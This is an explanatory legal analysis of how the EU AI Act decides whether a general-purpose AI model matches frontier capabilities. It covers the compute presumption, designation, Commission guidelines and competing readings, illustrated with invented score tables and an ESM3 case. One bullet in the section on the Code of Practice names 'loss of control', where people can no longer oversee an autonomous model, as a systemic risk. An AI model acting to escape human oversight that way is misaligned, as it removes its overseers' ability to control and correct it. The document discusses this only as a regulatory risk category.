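# What counts as matching or exceeding frontier capabilities under the EU AI Act

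## What is the high-impact capabilities test, and when is it applied?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into other firms' products. The large language models behind chatbots are the standard example. Providers, the companies that develop such models and place them on the EU market, all have some documentation duties. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have considerably more duties, and the basic way for a model to fall into that class is to have "high-impact capabilities".

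*Article 3* in the European Commission's text of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those which "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The test is therefore relative. A model qualifies by matching the best models of its day, whatever they can do. Here, "frontier" means the level of those models, and "parity" means a finding that a model has reached or passed it. Article 3 does not include a score, a list of tests, or a rule for a model that matches the frontier in some capabilities but lags in others.

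The same article defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than everyday usage does. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, in a way that can spread through the products built on it. On a literal reading, the term excludes any harm that much weaker models can cause equally well, however serious. The comparison with the frontier therefore determines which models the extra rules cover and partly determines which risks their providers must manage.

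### Three routes into the class

The classification rules are in the European Commission's *Article 51*. Under the basic route, Article 51(1)(a), a model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. No official decision is needed. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), classification takes effect and the duties begin as soon as the model meets the condition.

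Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This threshold is a hundred times the figure that the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The count covers all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Because the presumption is about capability, a provider can contest it by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models.

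Recital 111 of the AI Act explains the reasoning behind the shortcut. (Recitals are the explanatory passages at the head of an EU law; they help courts interpret the articles but create no duties.) It describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and calls the threshold "initial". The legislators expected the Commission to adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improved, and to add benchmarks. Compute is a practical measure because a provider can estimate it before training starts. Its weakness is that better methods let developers reach the same capability with less of it.

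Designation is the remaining route. The Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of experts, that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities. It must take account of seven criteria, set out in Holistic AI's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the annex that the company has checked against the official text. They are:

- the number of parameters, which are the values that a model learns in training;
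- the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost or energy use;
- the modalities, meaning the kinds of input and output that the model handles, with "state of the art thresholds" for each;
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- reach in the EU market, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users;
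- the number of registered end-users.

Some of these criteria have little to do with matching the frontier. A model that lags the frontier but is widely used in European offices could, on the Act's wording, be designated for its impact alone. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the Act does not resolve the conflict. The Act also describes the standard for designation in two ways. Recital 111 requires equivalence to what the compute threshold captures, whereas Article 51 requires equivalence to high-impact capabilities as defined. The two standards are the same while the threshold tracks the frontier, but once ordinary models pass 10^25 FLOPs, the recital's becomes much easier to meet. Article 51 should prevail because it is the operative text.

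### What classification costs

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties for providers of models with systemic risk, including notifying the Commission, assessing and mitigating risks, and reporting incidents. These providers must also evaluate their models and protect both the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Providers who release a model under an open-source licence can be exempt from some of the documentation duties, but not if the model is classed as having systemic risk.

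These duties are continuing, and risk assessment must carry on throughout the model's life. The Commission counts that life from the start of the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities, and treats the provider's later versions as the same model. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine non-compliant providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

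### When parity comes up

The test will probably be applied most often when providers notify the European Commission about a model. *Article 52* requires a provider to do so within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate computing power well in advance, so a provider will often know before training begins that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold. The Commission expects the provider to estimate the model's training compute at that stage and notify based on that estimate.

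Under Article 52(2), a provider may submit arguments with its notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. On its face, the provision addresses models that do have high-impact capabilities, so it is an odd fit for a dispute over whether a model matches the frontier. In its 2025 guidelines, however, the Commission also accepts the argument that a model presents no systemic risk because it does not match the frontier, since systemic risks are specific to models that do. The provider must supply the evidence for this. Safeguards do not help, because the Commission considers that a model with good mitigations still poses the risk and that the provider must keep managing it.

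The guidelines are the nearest thing to an official account of how the comparison would run. Three of their positions matter most.

The European Commission expects the level a model must reach to change over time "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". This follows from the definition, which refers to whichever models are most advanced. A result that would have put a model at the frontier in 2024 may therefore fall well short in 2026. The Commission also treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst" the most advanced models, which suggests that a model need not equal the single best one. This is an interpretation of Article 3, which calls for a comparison of capabilities rather than a judgment about whether a whole model belongs to a leading group.

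The Commission asks for benchmark results as evidence, and it will accept forecasts if the model does not exist yet. A forecast usually relies on a scaling analysis, in which developers train smaller versions of the model, plot how scores rise with compute, and extend the curve to the planned size. Providers are also "strongly advised" to supply any other information relevant to capability, such as the architecture, the number of training examples, the tools the model is expected to use and how much text it can take in at once.

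The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.2 × 10^25 operations starts from a better position than one at fifty times that amount. Judging a rebuttal of the compute presumption partly by compute is somewhat circular, but it is defensible because the size of the excess provides more information than the fact that the model crossed the threshold, particularly when the threshold is old.

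The Commission asks whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". Suppose a provider notifies in January for a training run that will finish in July. The Commission then compares the model's forecast July scores with the most advanced models in January, and ignores any stronger models that rivals release in between. This makes classification more likely for a model near the boundary. The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's argument against classification. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

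Designation involves the same comparison, but the Commission makes the case that the model's capabilities are equivalent to those at the frontier. It weighs benchmark scores against the other criteria in Annex XIII. In preliminary guidance on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), the Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive".

A provider whose model the Commission has designated may request reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. Advances at the frontier seem likely to qualify, since the Commission considers that the level of high-impact capabilities rises over time. But Article 52(5) covers only models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII. A provider whose model was classified through the compute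 presumption has no equivalent right to argue later that the model no longer belongs in the class.

The capability condition in Article 51(1)(a) does not depend on compute, so an efficient model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the compute threshold, still counts as a systemic-risk model if it matches the frontier. Article 52(1) appears to require notification from any provider whose model meets this condition, but the Commission reads it more narrowly. Until a delegated act says otherwise, it considers notification mandatory only when a model crosses the compute threshold, or when someone modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities and the modification passes a separate threshold. On that reading, the provider of the efficient model would owe the full systemic-risk duties without having to notify the Commission, and would have to find out that it owed them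 by comparing its model's results with those of other models. In practice the Commission would probably have to designate such a model, in which case the duties would start on the day the provider learned of the decision.

All of this is the Commission's interpretation. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act.

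### The position in December 2026

Article 51(3) provides a way to supply the missing method. It requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to amend the thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2 (although paragraph 1 contains no number) and to supplement "benchmarks and indicators" when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Under Recital 111, the tools the Commission chooses should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a delegated act within three months.

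No such act was in force on 27 July 2026. The Commission's copy of Article 51, current to that date, still has the original 10^25 threshold and no benchmarks. There has been no public sign of a delegated act on the subject since, and one does not seem to have been close. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note from February that listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and the systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update of the threshold, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months. If that forecast is right, the presumption will apply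 to a growing number of models that are some way behind the leaders, and more providers will have a reason to argue that their models do not match the most advanced ones.

The legislators could have addressed this in 2026 but did not. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In the full text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, the amendments go from Article 50 directly to Article 56, leaving Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. Annex XIII is also unchanged, and a revised Article 97 restates the Commission's power to adopt the delegated acts.

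Technical standards have not filled the gap either. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies for any on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service keeps up to date. The European Commission (2025) has released six outside reports through its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. They offer advice, including a scoring method for identifying high-impact capabilities.

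Enforcement has begun even though there is no official capability benchmark. The duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, noted that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties, so the Office is already sorting providers into the two groups. Without a benchmark, it most likely relied on the compute reported in providers' notifications.

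### Recorded results and jagged profiles

If a case did depend on whether a model matched the most advanced models, the word "recorded" would matter a good deal. The definition refers to capabilities that someone has measured and written down, so an ability that nobody has tested is not part of the standard for other models, even if it exists.

The word "recorded" applies only to the reference models, which set the standard for comparison, so only their recorded capabilities count. The candidate, the model whose status is in question, must have capabilities that match or exceed those. Article 51 requires an evaluation of the candidate's capabilities, but they need not have been recorded before, so a provider cannot avoid the test by declining to publish scores.

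The Act does not rank the different sources of recorded capabilities or require that a record be public. Providers publish results for their own models at launch, generally under conditions they choose. Independent testers run the same models and may get different numbers. The Commission can now carry out evaluations itself, and companies hold internal results that outsiders never see. Article 3 does set one limit, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A laboratory's unreleased prototype may be the strongest model in existence, but its results arguably do not count towards the frontier for this purpose.

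Most of the recorded evidence on model capabilities consists of benchmark scores. A science benchmark might measure the percentage of several hundred exam questions that a model answers correctly. A coding benchmark might measure the share of its repairs to faulty programs that pass automatic checks. Each score measures performance on one set of tasks under one set of conditions. A model's scores, grouped by domain, make up its capability profile, which is jagged when it is high in some domains and low in others. The figures below are invented, but the shape of the profile is common.

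| Domain | Reference model | Candidate model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 78% | 81% |
| Mathematics | 90% | 92% |
| Biology | 71% | 55% |
| Understanding images | 66% | 43% |

The candidate is slightly ahead of the reference model in coding and mathematics and far behind it in biology and images. Some of its capabilities exceed those recorded in the reference model, but it lacks others that the reference model has.

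## Must a model match the frontier in everything, in one domain, or overall?

A lawyer could read the definition of high-impact capabilities in three ways. On the every-domain reading, a model has high-impact capabilities only if it reaches the frontier in each domain that testers measure. On the one-domain reading, reaching it in a single domain is enough. On the overall reading, testers judge the results as a whole, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another.

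EU lawyers usually interpret a provision by its wording, legal context and purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies these methods to a different set of rules for the same providers, and adds two general principles of EU law. Proportionality requires that a burden go no further than necessary to achieve its aim, which counts against the one-domain reading. Effet utile ("useful effect") favours readings that let a provision achieve its purpose, which counts against the every-domain reading.

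### A specialist and a near-frontier generalist

The scores below are invented. Specialist A is excellent at mathematics and mediocre elsewhere, while model B is slightly behind the reference model in everything.

| Domain | Reference model | Specialist A | Near-frontier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 92 | 88 |
| Coding | 85 | 70 | 83 |
| Cyber | 70 | 55 | 69 |
| Biology | 80 | 65 | 78 |
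| Mean | 81.25 | 70.5 | 79.5 |

Suppose a match means equalling or beating the reference score, with no tolerance. B fails on all three readings because it trails by one or two points in each domain. A trails by 15 points in three of the four domains but leads by two points in mathematics, so it qualifies on the one-domain reading. That reading would therefore include only A, which most engineers would call the weaker of the two models.

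If a regulator allowed a shortfall of two points, the lines would fall to 88, 83, 68 and 78, and the line for the mean would fall to 79.25. B would then qualify on every reading. A's results would not change, because it would need a tolerance of almost 11 points to qualify overall and 15 points to qualify in every domain. The size of the tolerance therefore matters much more than the choice of reading for a near-frontier generalist such as B, and much less for a specialist such as A.

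The one-domain and every-domain readings also depend heavily on how finely testers divide up the field. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of matching the frontier in any given domain, and the domains are independent. With four domains, it has a 76% chance of matching in at least one and a chance below 1% of matching in all of them. With ten domains, the figures are 97% and less than 0.001%. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so the actual effect would be smaller but in the same direction. A regulator who split "coding" into five sub-domains would make the one-domain test easier to meet and the every-domain test harder. The split would affect an average only if it changed how much weight coding carries.

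### When no single model is the frontier

The definition refers to the most advanced models in the plural, and leading models have different strengths. Add a second frontier model to the example:

| Domain | First frontier model | Second frontier model | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 84 | 90 |
| Coding | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| Cyber | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| Biology | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Mean | 81.25 | 81.25 | 83.75 |

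The last column is a composite of the best score in each domain, and nobody has built a model with all those scores. If it sets the standard, neither frontier model matches the frontier in every domain. The first is five points short in both coding and cyber, and the second is six short in mathematics and four short in biology, so both would fail even with a two-point tolerance. Both providers could then contest the compute presumption by pointing to each other's best results, and the class that the Act created for the most advanced models would exclude their models. This is the most serious objection to the every-domain reading, and it gets stronger as more companies reach the frontier, because each new leader can raise the composite where the others are weaker.

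Less strict rules have the same problem if they use the composite. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) compared such rules for the Joint Research Centre, although for the separate question of whether a model is general-purpose. They found that requiring competence in every domain excludes strong models with an occasional weakness, and they suggested that competence in three of four domains might be enough. In the example above, both frontier models would fail even that test because each has the best score in only two domains. The rule works better for Burden and colleagues' question because they measure competence against a fixed level, which does not rise when a rival improves.

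Both frontier models would also fail an overall test against the composite with a two-point tolerance, because they average 81.25, which is 2.5 points below the composite's average. An overall comparison therefore has to use the total of a model that exists.

One of two ways to repair the every-domain reading is to ask whether the candidate matches any single frontier model in every domain. Each frontier model then passes because it matches itself, but the test still gives odd results. A model scoring 87, 87, 74 and 79 averages 81.75, higher than either leader. Yet even with a two-point tolerance, it fails to match the first leader in mathematics and the second in coding.

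The other way to repair the every-domain reading is to require a model to match the lowest frontier score in each domain, which gives minimum scores of 84, 85, 70 and 76. Both leaders and the all-rounder pass. This is the best version of the reading, but it depends on which models belong to the leading group. If specialist A were included for its mathematics, the minimums would drop to 84, 70, 55 and 65, and a model with a mean of 68.5 could count as having high-impact capabilities.

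Someone therefore has to decide which models are the most advanced before comparing anything with them, and that is a judgment about whole models. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) acknowledge this in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They combine benchmark results into a weighted average and place the line between the least capable model in the "most advanced" group and the most capable model outside it, but they leave the choice of the reference model to the enforcement authority. That choice may be easy when two or three models are clearly ahead, but Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) point out in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that it becomes hard during a plateau, when it is unclear which models count as the most advanced.

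### What the text supports

The wording gives some support to each reading. The best textual argument for the one-domain reading starts from Article 3(64), which defines "high-impact capabilities", and Article 51, which covers models that have them. In ordinary English, a model with frontier-level mathematics has capabilities that match some of those recorded in the leading models. The plural "capabilities" is only a small obstacle, since mathematics covers several abilities.

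The every-domain reading relies on the word "the". A candidate's capabilities must match "the capabilities" recorded in the most advanced models, which could mean all of them. One word is weak support for this reading, especially in a law with 24 equally authentic language versions, several of them in languages without articles. The reading would also be hard to apply. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's "full range of capabilities" better once it is on the market, yet providers often have to notify before training has finished, when nobody could show that a model matches the frontier in everything.

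The overall reading relies on the phrase "most advanced", which ranks models rather than individual skills. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) quotes a similar, earlier definition of frontier AI as general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In that definition, the models must do the matching, and breadth is part of the same test. The Act's drafters used almost the same words but made the capabilities the subject. An advocate of the one-domain reading could argue that the change was deliberate, but there is little evidence that anyone considered it.

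The structure of the Act points more clearly towards the overall reading. Training compute is a rough guide to a model's general strength, but it poorly predicts whether the model excels at any one thing. According to the European Commission, the compute threshold exists to "single out the most advanced models". The guidelines likewise refer to a single level of capabilities that a model must reach, and under Recital 111, benchmarks should predict a model's generality as well as its capabilities and risk. A test that a model could pass on mathematics alone would fit badly with this emphasis on general capability.

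The designation route provides another structural argument for the overall reading. It is open to models with equivalent capabilities or impact. If matching the frontier in one domain already satisfied the basic route, it would be hard to say which models have equivalent capabilities without having matching ones. On the overall reading, designation would clearly cover models with an unusual profile but comparable significance. The argument is not conclusive, because designation would still be useful for models with a large reach even if one domain were enough.

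### Why one strong ability might be enough

The case for the one-domain reading is mainly about purpose. A person who wants help with a pathogen does not need a model that is also good at coding, so two models that give equally good help with biology pose much the same danger from that help, even if one is 20 points worse at mathematics. An average can hide this danger. In the example, a model with the first leader's score of 80 in biology and 60 in everything else would have a mean of 65 and look unremarkable.

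The Act's definition of systemic risk fits this argument fairly well. It requires a risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, which Hacker and colleagues take to mean that the most advanced models make the risk significantly larger. This falls between two other readings they consider. One refers to the category of risk, such as cyberattacks, but older models already contribute to most categories. The other covers any risk from an ability that advanced models happen to have, such as producing text, which would include almost everything. A specialist model that matches the most advanced ones in biology could increase the risk by a similar amount, but one that matches them only in mathematics probably would not. The argument therefore works best if the domain has to be a dangerous one.

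Without that limit, the one-domain reading covers too many models. Hacker and colleagues partly address this by arguing that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification. On their account, a model must also present a significant systemic risk that can spread through the products built on it. Specialist A would pass the capability test on its mathematics but would not be classified, because it poses no such risk.

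The European Commission, however, puts classification first and any argument about risk afterwards. On the one-domain reading, A's provider would owe the full duties while it argued that the model posed no systemic risk. If A had used less than 10^25 operations, its provider might have no opportunity to make that argument, because providers make it with a notification that the Commission does not require below the threshold. This is a heavy burden for a model far behind the leaders in coding, cyber and biology, so proportionality counts against the one-domain reading here.

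Requiring a minimum score in each domain as well as an overall score would be a compromise, but it would exclude even more specialist models. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose something similar to save money on testing. In their illustration, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, needs no further tests. Models that pass take a hard science exam and a mathematics exam, with minimums of 40% and 45%, before anyone calculates an overall score. These filters are sensible for finding strong generalists, but a biology specialist that was poor at mathematics would fail at the second step, however good it was at biology.

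### Chess engines and weather models

Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, which prevents some of the stranger consequences of the one-domain reading. For example, a chess program does not have high-impact capabilities even if it beats every language model at chess.

The European Commission's guidelines say a model is probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission emphasizes language because it considers that no other modality gives models such a wide range of abilities. This rule of thumb has exceptions in both directions, because the classification depends on whether the model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

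The guidelines then list examples of narrow models, most of which used 10^24 operations, ten times the amount in the rule of thumb. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the Act's general-purpose rules even though it produces text. So are models that only play chess or video games, or only simulate weather or other physical systems. The Commission also excludes models that sharpen images, fill in damaged parts of them, or generate music from lyrics.

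Critics of the one-domain reading can use these examples to argue that it makes little sense to require breadth for a model to count as general-purpose and then ignore breadth when comparing the model with the frontier. The point is fair, but the examples also make the one-domain reading less extreme than it first appears. The only specialists it covers are those like specialist A, which are broad enough to count as general-purpose and have one exceptional strength.

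### Image and video generators

The guidelines accept that models that generate images or video from text may be general-purpose, because they can produce a wide range of visual content for many uses. But such a model may be unable to write a working program or solve an equation. If the comparison covers mathematics, coding, cyber and biology, even the best image generator would not match the frontier in every domain or overall.

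The Annex XIII criteria for designation, as Holistic AI reproduces them, include "state of the art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality". This is the strongest textual evidence against a single comparison across all capabilities. Annex XIII formally governs only designation, but the phrase uses the term "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines, and it assumes that the threshold may differ between, say, text and images.

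The annex supports comparing models within a modality, such as image generators with other image generators, but it does not support comparing them in one domain alone. A modality is a kind of input or output, while a domain is a subject or a type of task, so mathematics, coding and biology questions can all arrive as text. Specialist A therefore cannot rely on the annex to ask for a comparison on mathematics alone, nor can the Commission rely on it to impose one. In their test for general-purpose models, Burden and colleagues similarly choose tasks that suit the modality for which the developer built the model, and where a model has several modalities they accept competence in any one of them.

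An overall comparison within each modality best fits the text as a whole. A leading image generator would then have high-impact capabilities because it matches the best image generators across the range of things they do. This reading also affects ordinary language models with patchy image understanding. In the invented profile at the end of the previous section, the candidate's mean is 8.5 points below the reference model's when image understanding counts as one of four equal domains, and 3.7 points below when it is excluded. A regulator might see the smaller gap quite differently.

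Comparing models within each modality would still miss some harmful image models. Hacker and colleagues note that the models people use to create fake nude pictures of real individuals are often well behind the frontier. A model that far behind does not match the leaders overall or in any one domain, so no version of the parity test would include it. The Commission would have to designate it for its impact, if it could do so at all.

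### The protein model ESM3

ESM3, a model from EvolutionaryScale, works with the amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function of proteins. A user supplies part of this information and the model fills in the rest, so it can be used to design new proteins. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. The larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, are available only through an online service with safety filters.

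Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Act's strictest duties should cover ESM3. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and not based on experimental measurements. However, they conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, and propose that the Commission designate it on a broader interpretation of "general-purpose".

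They argue that the Act never says whether generality within one field counts. ESM3 can perform several arguably distinct tasks: generating sequences, predicting structures, working backwards from a structure to a sequence, and labelling a protein's function. Recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on large amounts of data in a particular way. Annex XIII lists "biological sequences" as a type of input and output, which shows that the legislators had such data in mind. They see the Commission's guidelines, which emphasise human language, as the main obstacle to treating ESM3 as general.

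Annex XIII does not imply that a model limited to proteins is general-purpose, because its wording would also fit a language model that can read and write protein sequences. Recital 99 gives flexible generation of text, audio, images or video as the typical case, and ESM3's range is much narrower. The framework from Burden and colleagues would probably exclude ESM3 too. They would accept instructions in forms other than text, but they also look for comprehension, abstraction and logical reasoning, and ESM3 has no obvious way to show most of these.

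The compute figure that Qureshi and colleagues give for the smallest version of ESM3 also looks wrong. They put it at 1.07 × 10^24 operations, well above the Commission's 10^23 threshold. A standard estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of training data. With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^21. Their figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version far better. The smallest version, which anyone can download and which worries them most, therefore probably falls short on compute as well as on language.

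If the Commission nevertheless accepted ESM3 as general-purpose, the model would fail the every-domain reading and an ordinary overall comparison, because it does not write code or do mathematics. It would pass the one-domain reading if its results in protein design matched those of the leading general-purpose models. It might also pass an overall comparison limited to biological sequences, if the Commission treated these as a separate modality. Counting ESM3 as a frontier model therefore requires a broad view of what is general-purpose and a narrow view of what to compare. Each view is arguable, but together they come close to treating any good scientific model as a frontier model.

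Designation still requires the first of these steps, because both routes in Article 51(1) begin with "a general-purpose AI model". The Commission therefore cannot designate a model outside that category, however dangerous it is. Qureshi and colleagues recognise this, and also propose amending the Act so that a model meeting the Annex XIII criteria no longer has to be general-purpose. An amendment would be a more honest way to cover ESM3 than stretching the definition, although it would take much longer.

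### A general model tuned for cyber work

The choice of reading matters most for a general model that its developer has tuned for one purpose. Suppose a company's language model scores 80 in mathematics, 80 in coding, 66 in cyber and 74 in biology, for a mean of 75. The company trains it further on security tasks, and the new version scores 72, 82, 77 and 65, for a mean of 74. Its average is slightly lower, but it now beats both frontier models at cyber, where they score 70 and 75.

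The general-purpose test does not help here, because the tuned model can still do many different things. The model has high-impact capabilities on the one-domain reading once it reaches 77, but not on the overall reading, because it is more than seven points behind the leaders and no reasonable tolerance would cover that gap. That result is hard to accept if the rules are meant to catch models that can do serious harm.

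If the company had tuned its own frontier model, the result would already be in the class, because the European Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. A drop in the mathematics score would not remove it. If another firm did the tuning, the separate rules on modifications would apply.

If the versions are treated as one model, the guidelines do not specify which version's scores count. Taking the better result from either version in each domain gives 80, 82, 77 and 74, with a mean of 78.25. This is more than three points above either version's own mean, though no user can get all of those results from a single version. The composite problem therefore also arises for the candidate model. For an overall comparison, it seems more sensible to assess each version separately and classify the model if any version qualifies.

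On the overall reading, the tuned model would be handled through designation, whose criteria on autonomy and tools suit cyber work well. Under the guidelines, designation would remain possible even if the provider had earlier persuaded the Commission that the model was not at the frontier. But designation takes time, because the Commission has to learn about the model, assess it and reach a decision. Until the Commission informs the provider, the provider could sell a model that outperforms every frontier model at cyber work while being subject only to the basic duties.

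## Should general ability or hazardous ability be compared?

A regulator could compare a model with the frontier on general ability, meaning broad knowledge, reasoning and coding, or on hazardous ability, meaning how much the model could contribute to a large-scale harm. The examples so far have mixed the two by treating mathematics, coding, cyber and biology alike. A regulator would test mathematics to see how strong a model is, but would test cyber and biology mainly because of the harm that skill in them can cause.

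The obvious list of such harms is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in 2025 and which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, providers of systemic-risk models must always assess four risks, which Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, describes roughly as follows:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, where a model makes such an attack or accident easier;
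- loss of control, where people can no longer oversee or control a model that acts autonomously;
- cyber offence, where a model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, where a model distorts people's behaviour and causes significant harm on a large scale.

General and hazardous ability overlap, since a model that writes poor code will also be poor at breaking into networks. The Code's list of risk-related capabilities includes hazardous ones, such as offensive cyber skills and CBRN knowledge, and general ones, such as long-term planning, learning new tasks and using tools. A regulator choosing between the two is therefore mostly deciding which tests to run and how much each one counts.

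### What the definitions imply

The case for general ability goes as follows:

1. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities purely by rank and contains no reference to harm.
2. Article 3(65) then defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities. The definition of the capabilities comes first, so it has to work without the definition of the risk.
3. The compute presumption tracks general strength, not any particular danger.
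4. A regulator should therefore compare general ability and consider harm separately.

Recital 110 adds some support for comparing general ability. As Hacker and colleagues note, it describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities, which suggests that the legislators saw general ability as a warning sign. The argument is weakest at its first step, because Article 3(64) mentions neither hazards nor general skills such as mathematics and reasoning.

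The case for hazardous ability starts from the purpose of the class:

1. The class exists for models "with systemic risk", and most of the extra duties concern assessing and reducing that risk.
2. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.
3. No systemic risk can be specific to a harmless capability, such as writing good sonnets.
4. A regulator should therefore compare only the capabilities that can produce a systemic risk, and the Code lists them.

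The last step does not follow, because a risk can be specific to high-impact capabilities without every such capability being risky, just as a disease can be specific to cattle without every cow having it. The Code is also a poor guide to classification, because it sets out what providers should assess once their models are in the class. Its four risks are narrower than the Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). Hacker and colleagues point out that the definition includes fundamental rights, which are almost absent from the four risks.

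The Act's text supports comparing general ability more than hazardous ability, provided that models that score well on general benchmarks also tend to be more dangerous. This condition applies because the benchmarks that Recital 111 calls for should also predict systemic risk.

### Are high-impact capabilities enough for classification?

Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification. They concede that Article 51(1) seems to make them sufficient, because a model is classified if it meets "any of the following" conditions, and having high-impact capabilities is one of them. They object that every leading model would then count as systemically risky, even one whose near-perfect guardrails prevented all harm. They therefore read Article 51 together with the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), so a regulator would need evidence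 about both general ability and hazards before classifying a model.

The European Commission's guidelines treat capability as normally enough to classify a model as having systemic risk. Paragraph 5, in the copy published by PPC Land (2025), states that models above 10^25 operations are presumed to be models with systemic risk. Article 51(2) presumes only that they have high-impact capabilities, so the Commission's paraphrase omits the step that Hacker and colleagues want to add. The example of the well-guarded model would not persuade the Commission, which does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the class.

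Article 52(2) supports both readings. It lets providers argue that a capable model presents no systemic risk, which would be pointless if capability always settled the matter. But they can argue this only "exceptionally", which makes sense only if capability usually does settle it. The Commission's reading fits the text better. Under that reading, the provider has to produce evidence about hazards to get a model out of the class, whereas Hacker and colleagues would require such evidence to put a model in.

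### The proposal for a second trigger

Vanschoren's study for the Joint Research Centre would consider hazards earlier. Vanschoren, who also co-wrote the weighted-average proposal discussed in the previous section, recommends a "dual trigger" that adds safety benchmarks, which test for harmful outputs and behaviour, to capability benchmarks. His main reason is that a model's general capability does not always match how dangerous it is. For example, a model may score below the frontier on general tests and still help someone carry out a cyberattack. He also worries that too broad a class would burden smaller companies financially, and that thorough safety testing is expensive.

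He therefore proposes two tiers. Tier 1 consists of cheap tests of general ability for all general-purpose models, plus quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, such as simulated conversations with users. A model that scores below a minimum and shows no warning signs usually needs no further testing. Tier 2 consists of targeted tests for risks such as CBRN, cyber offence and manipulation. It covers models above the minimum and any model intended for a high-risk field, such as medical diagnostics or critical infrastructure. A group of experts from several disciplines would set the minimum, and Vanschoren suggests reviewing the safety benchmarks every six months.

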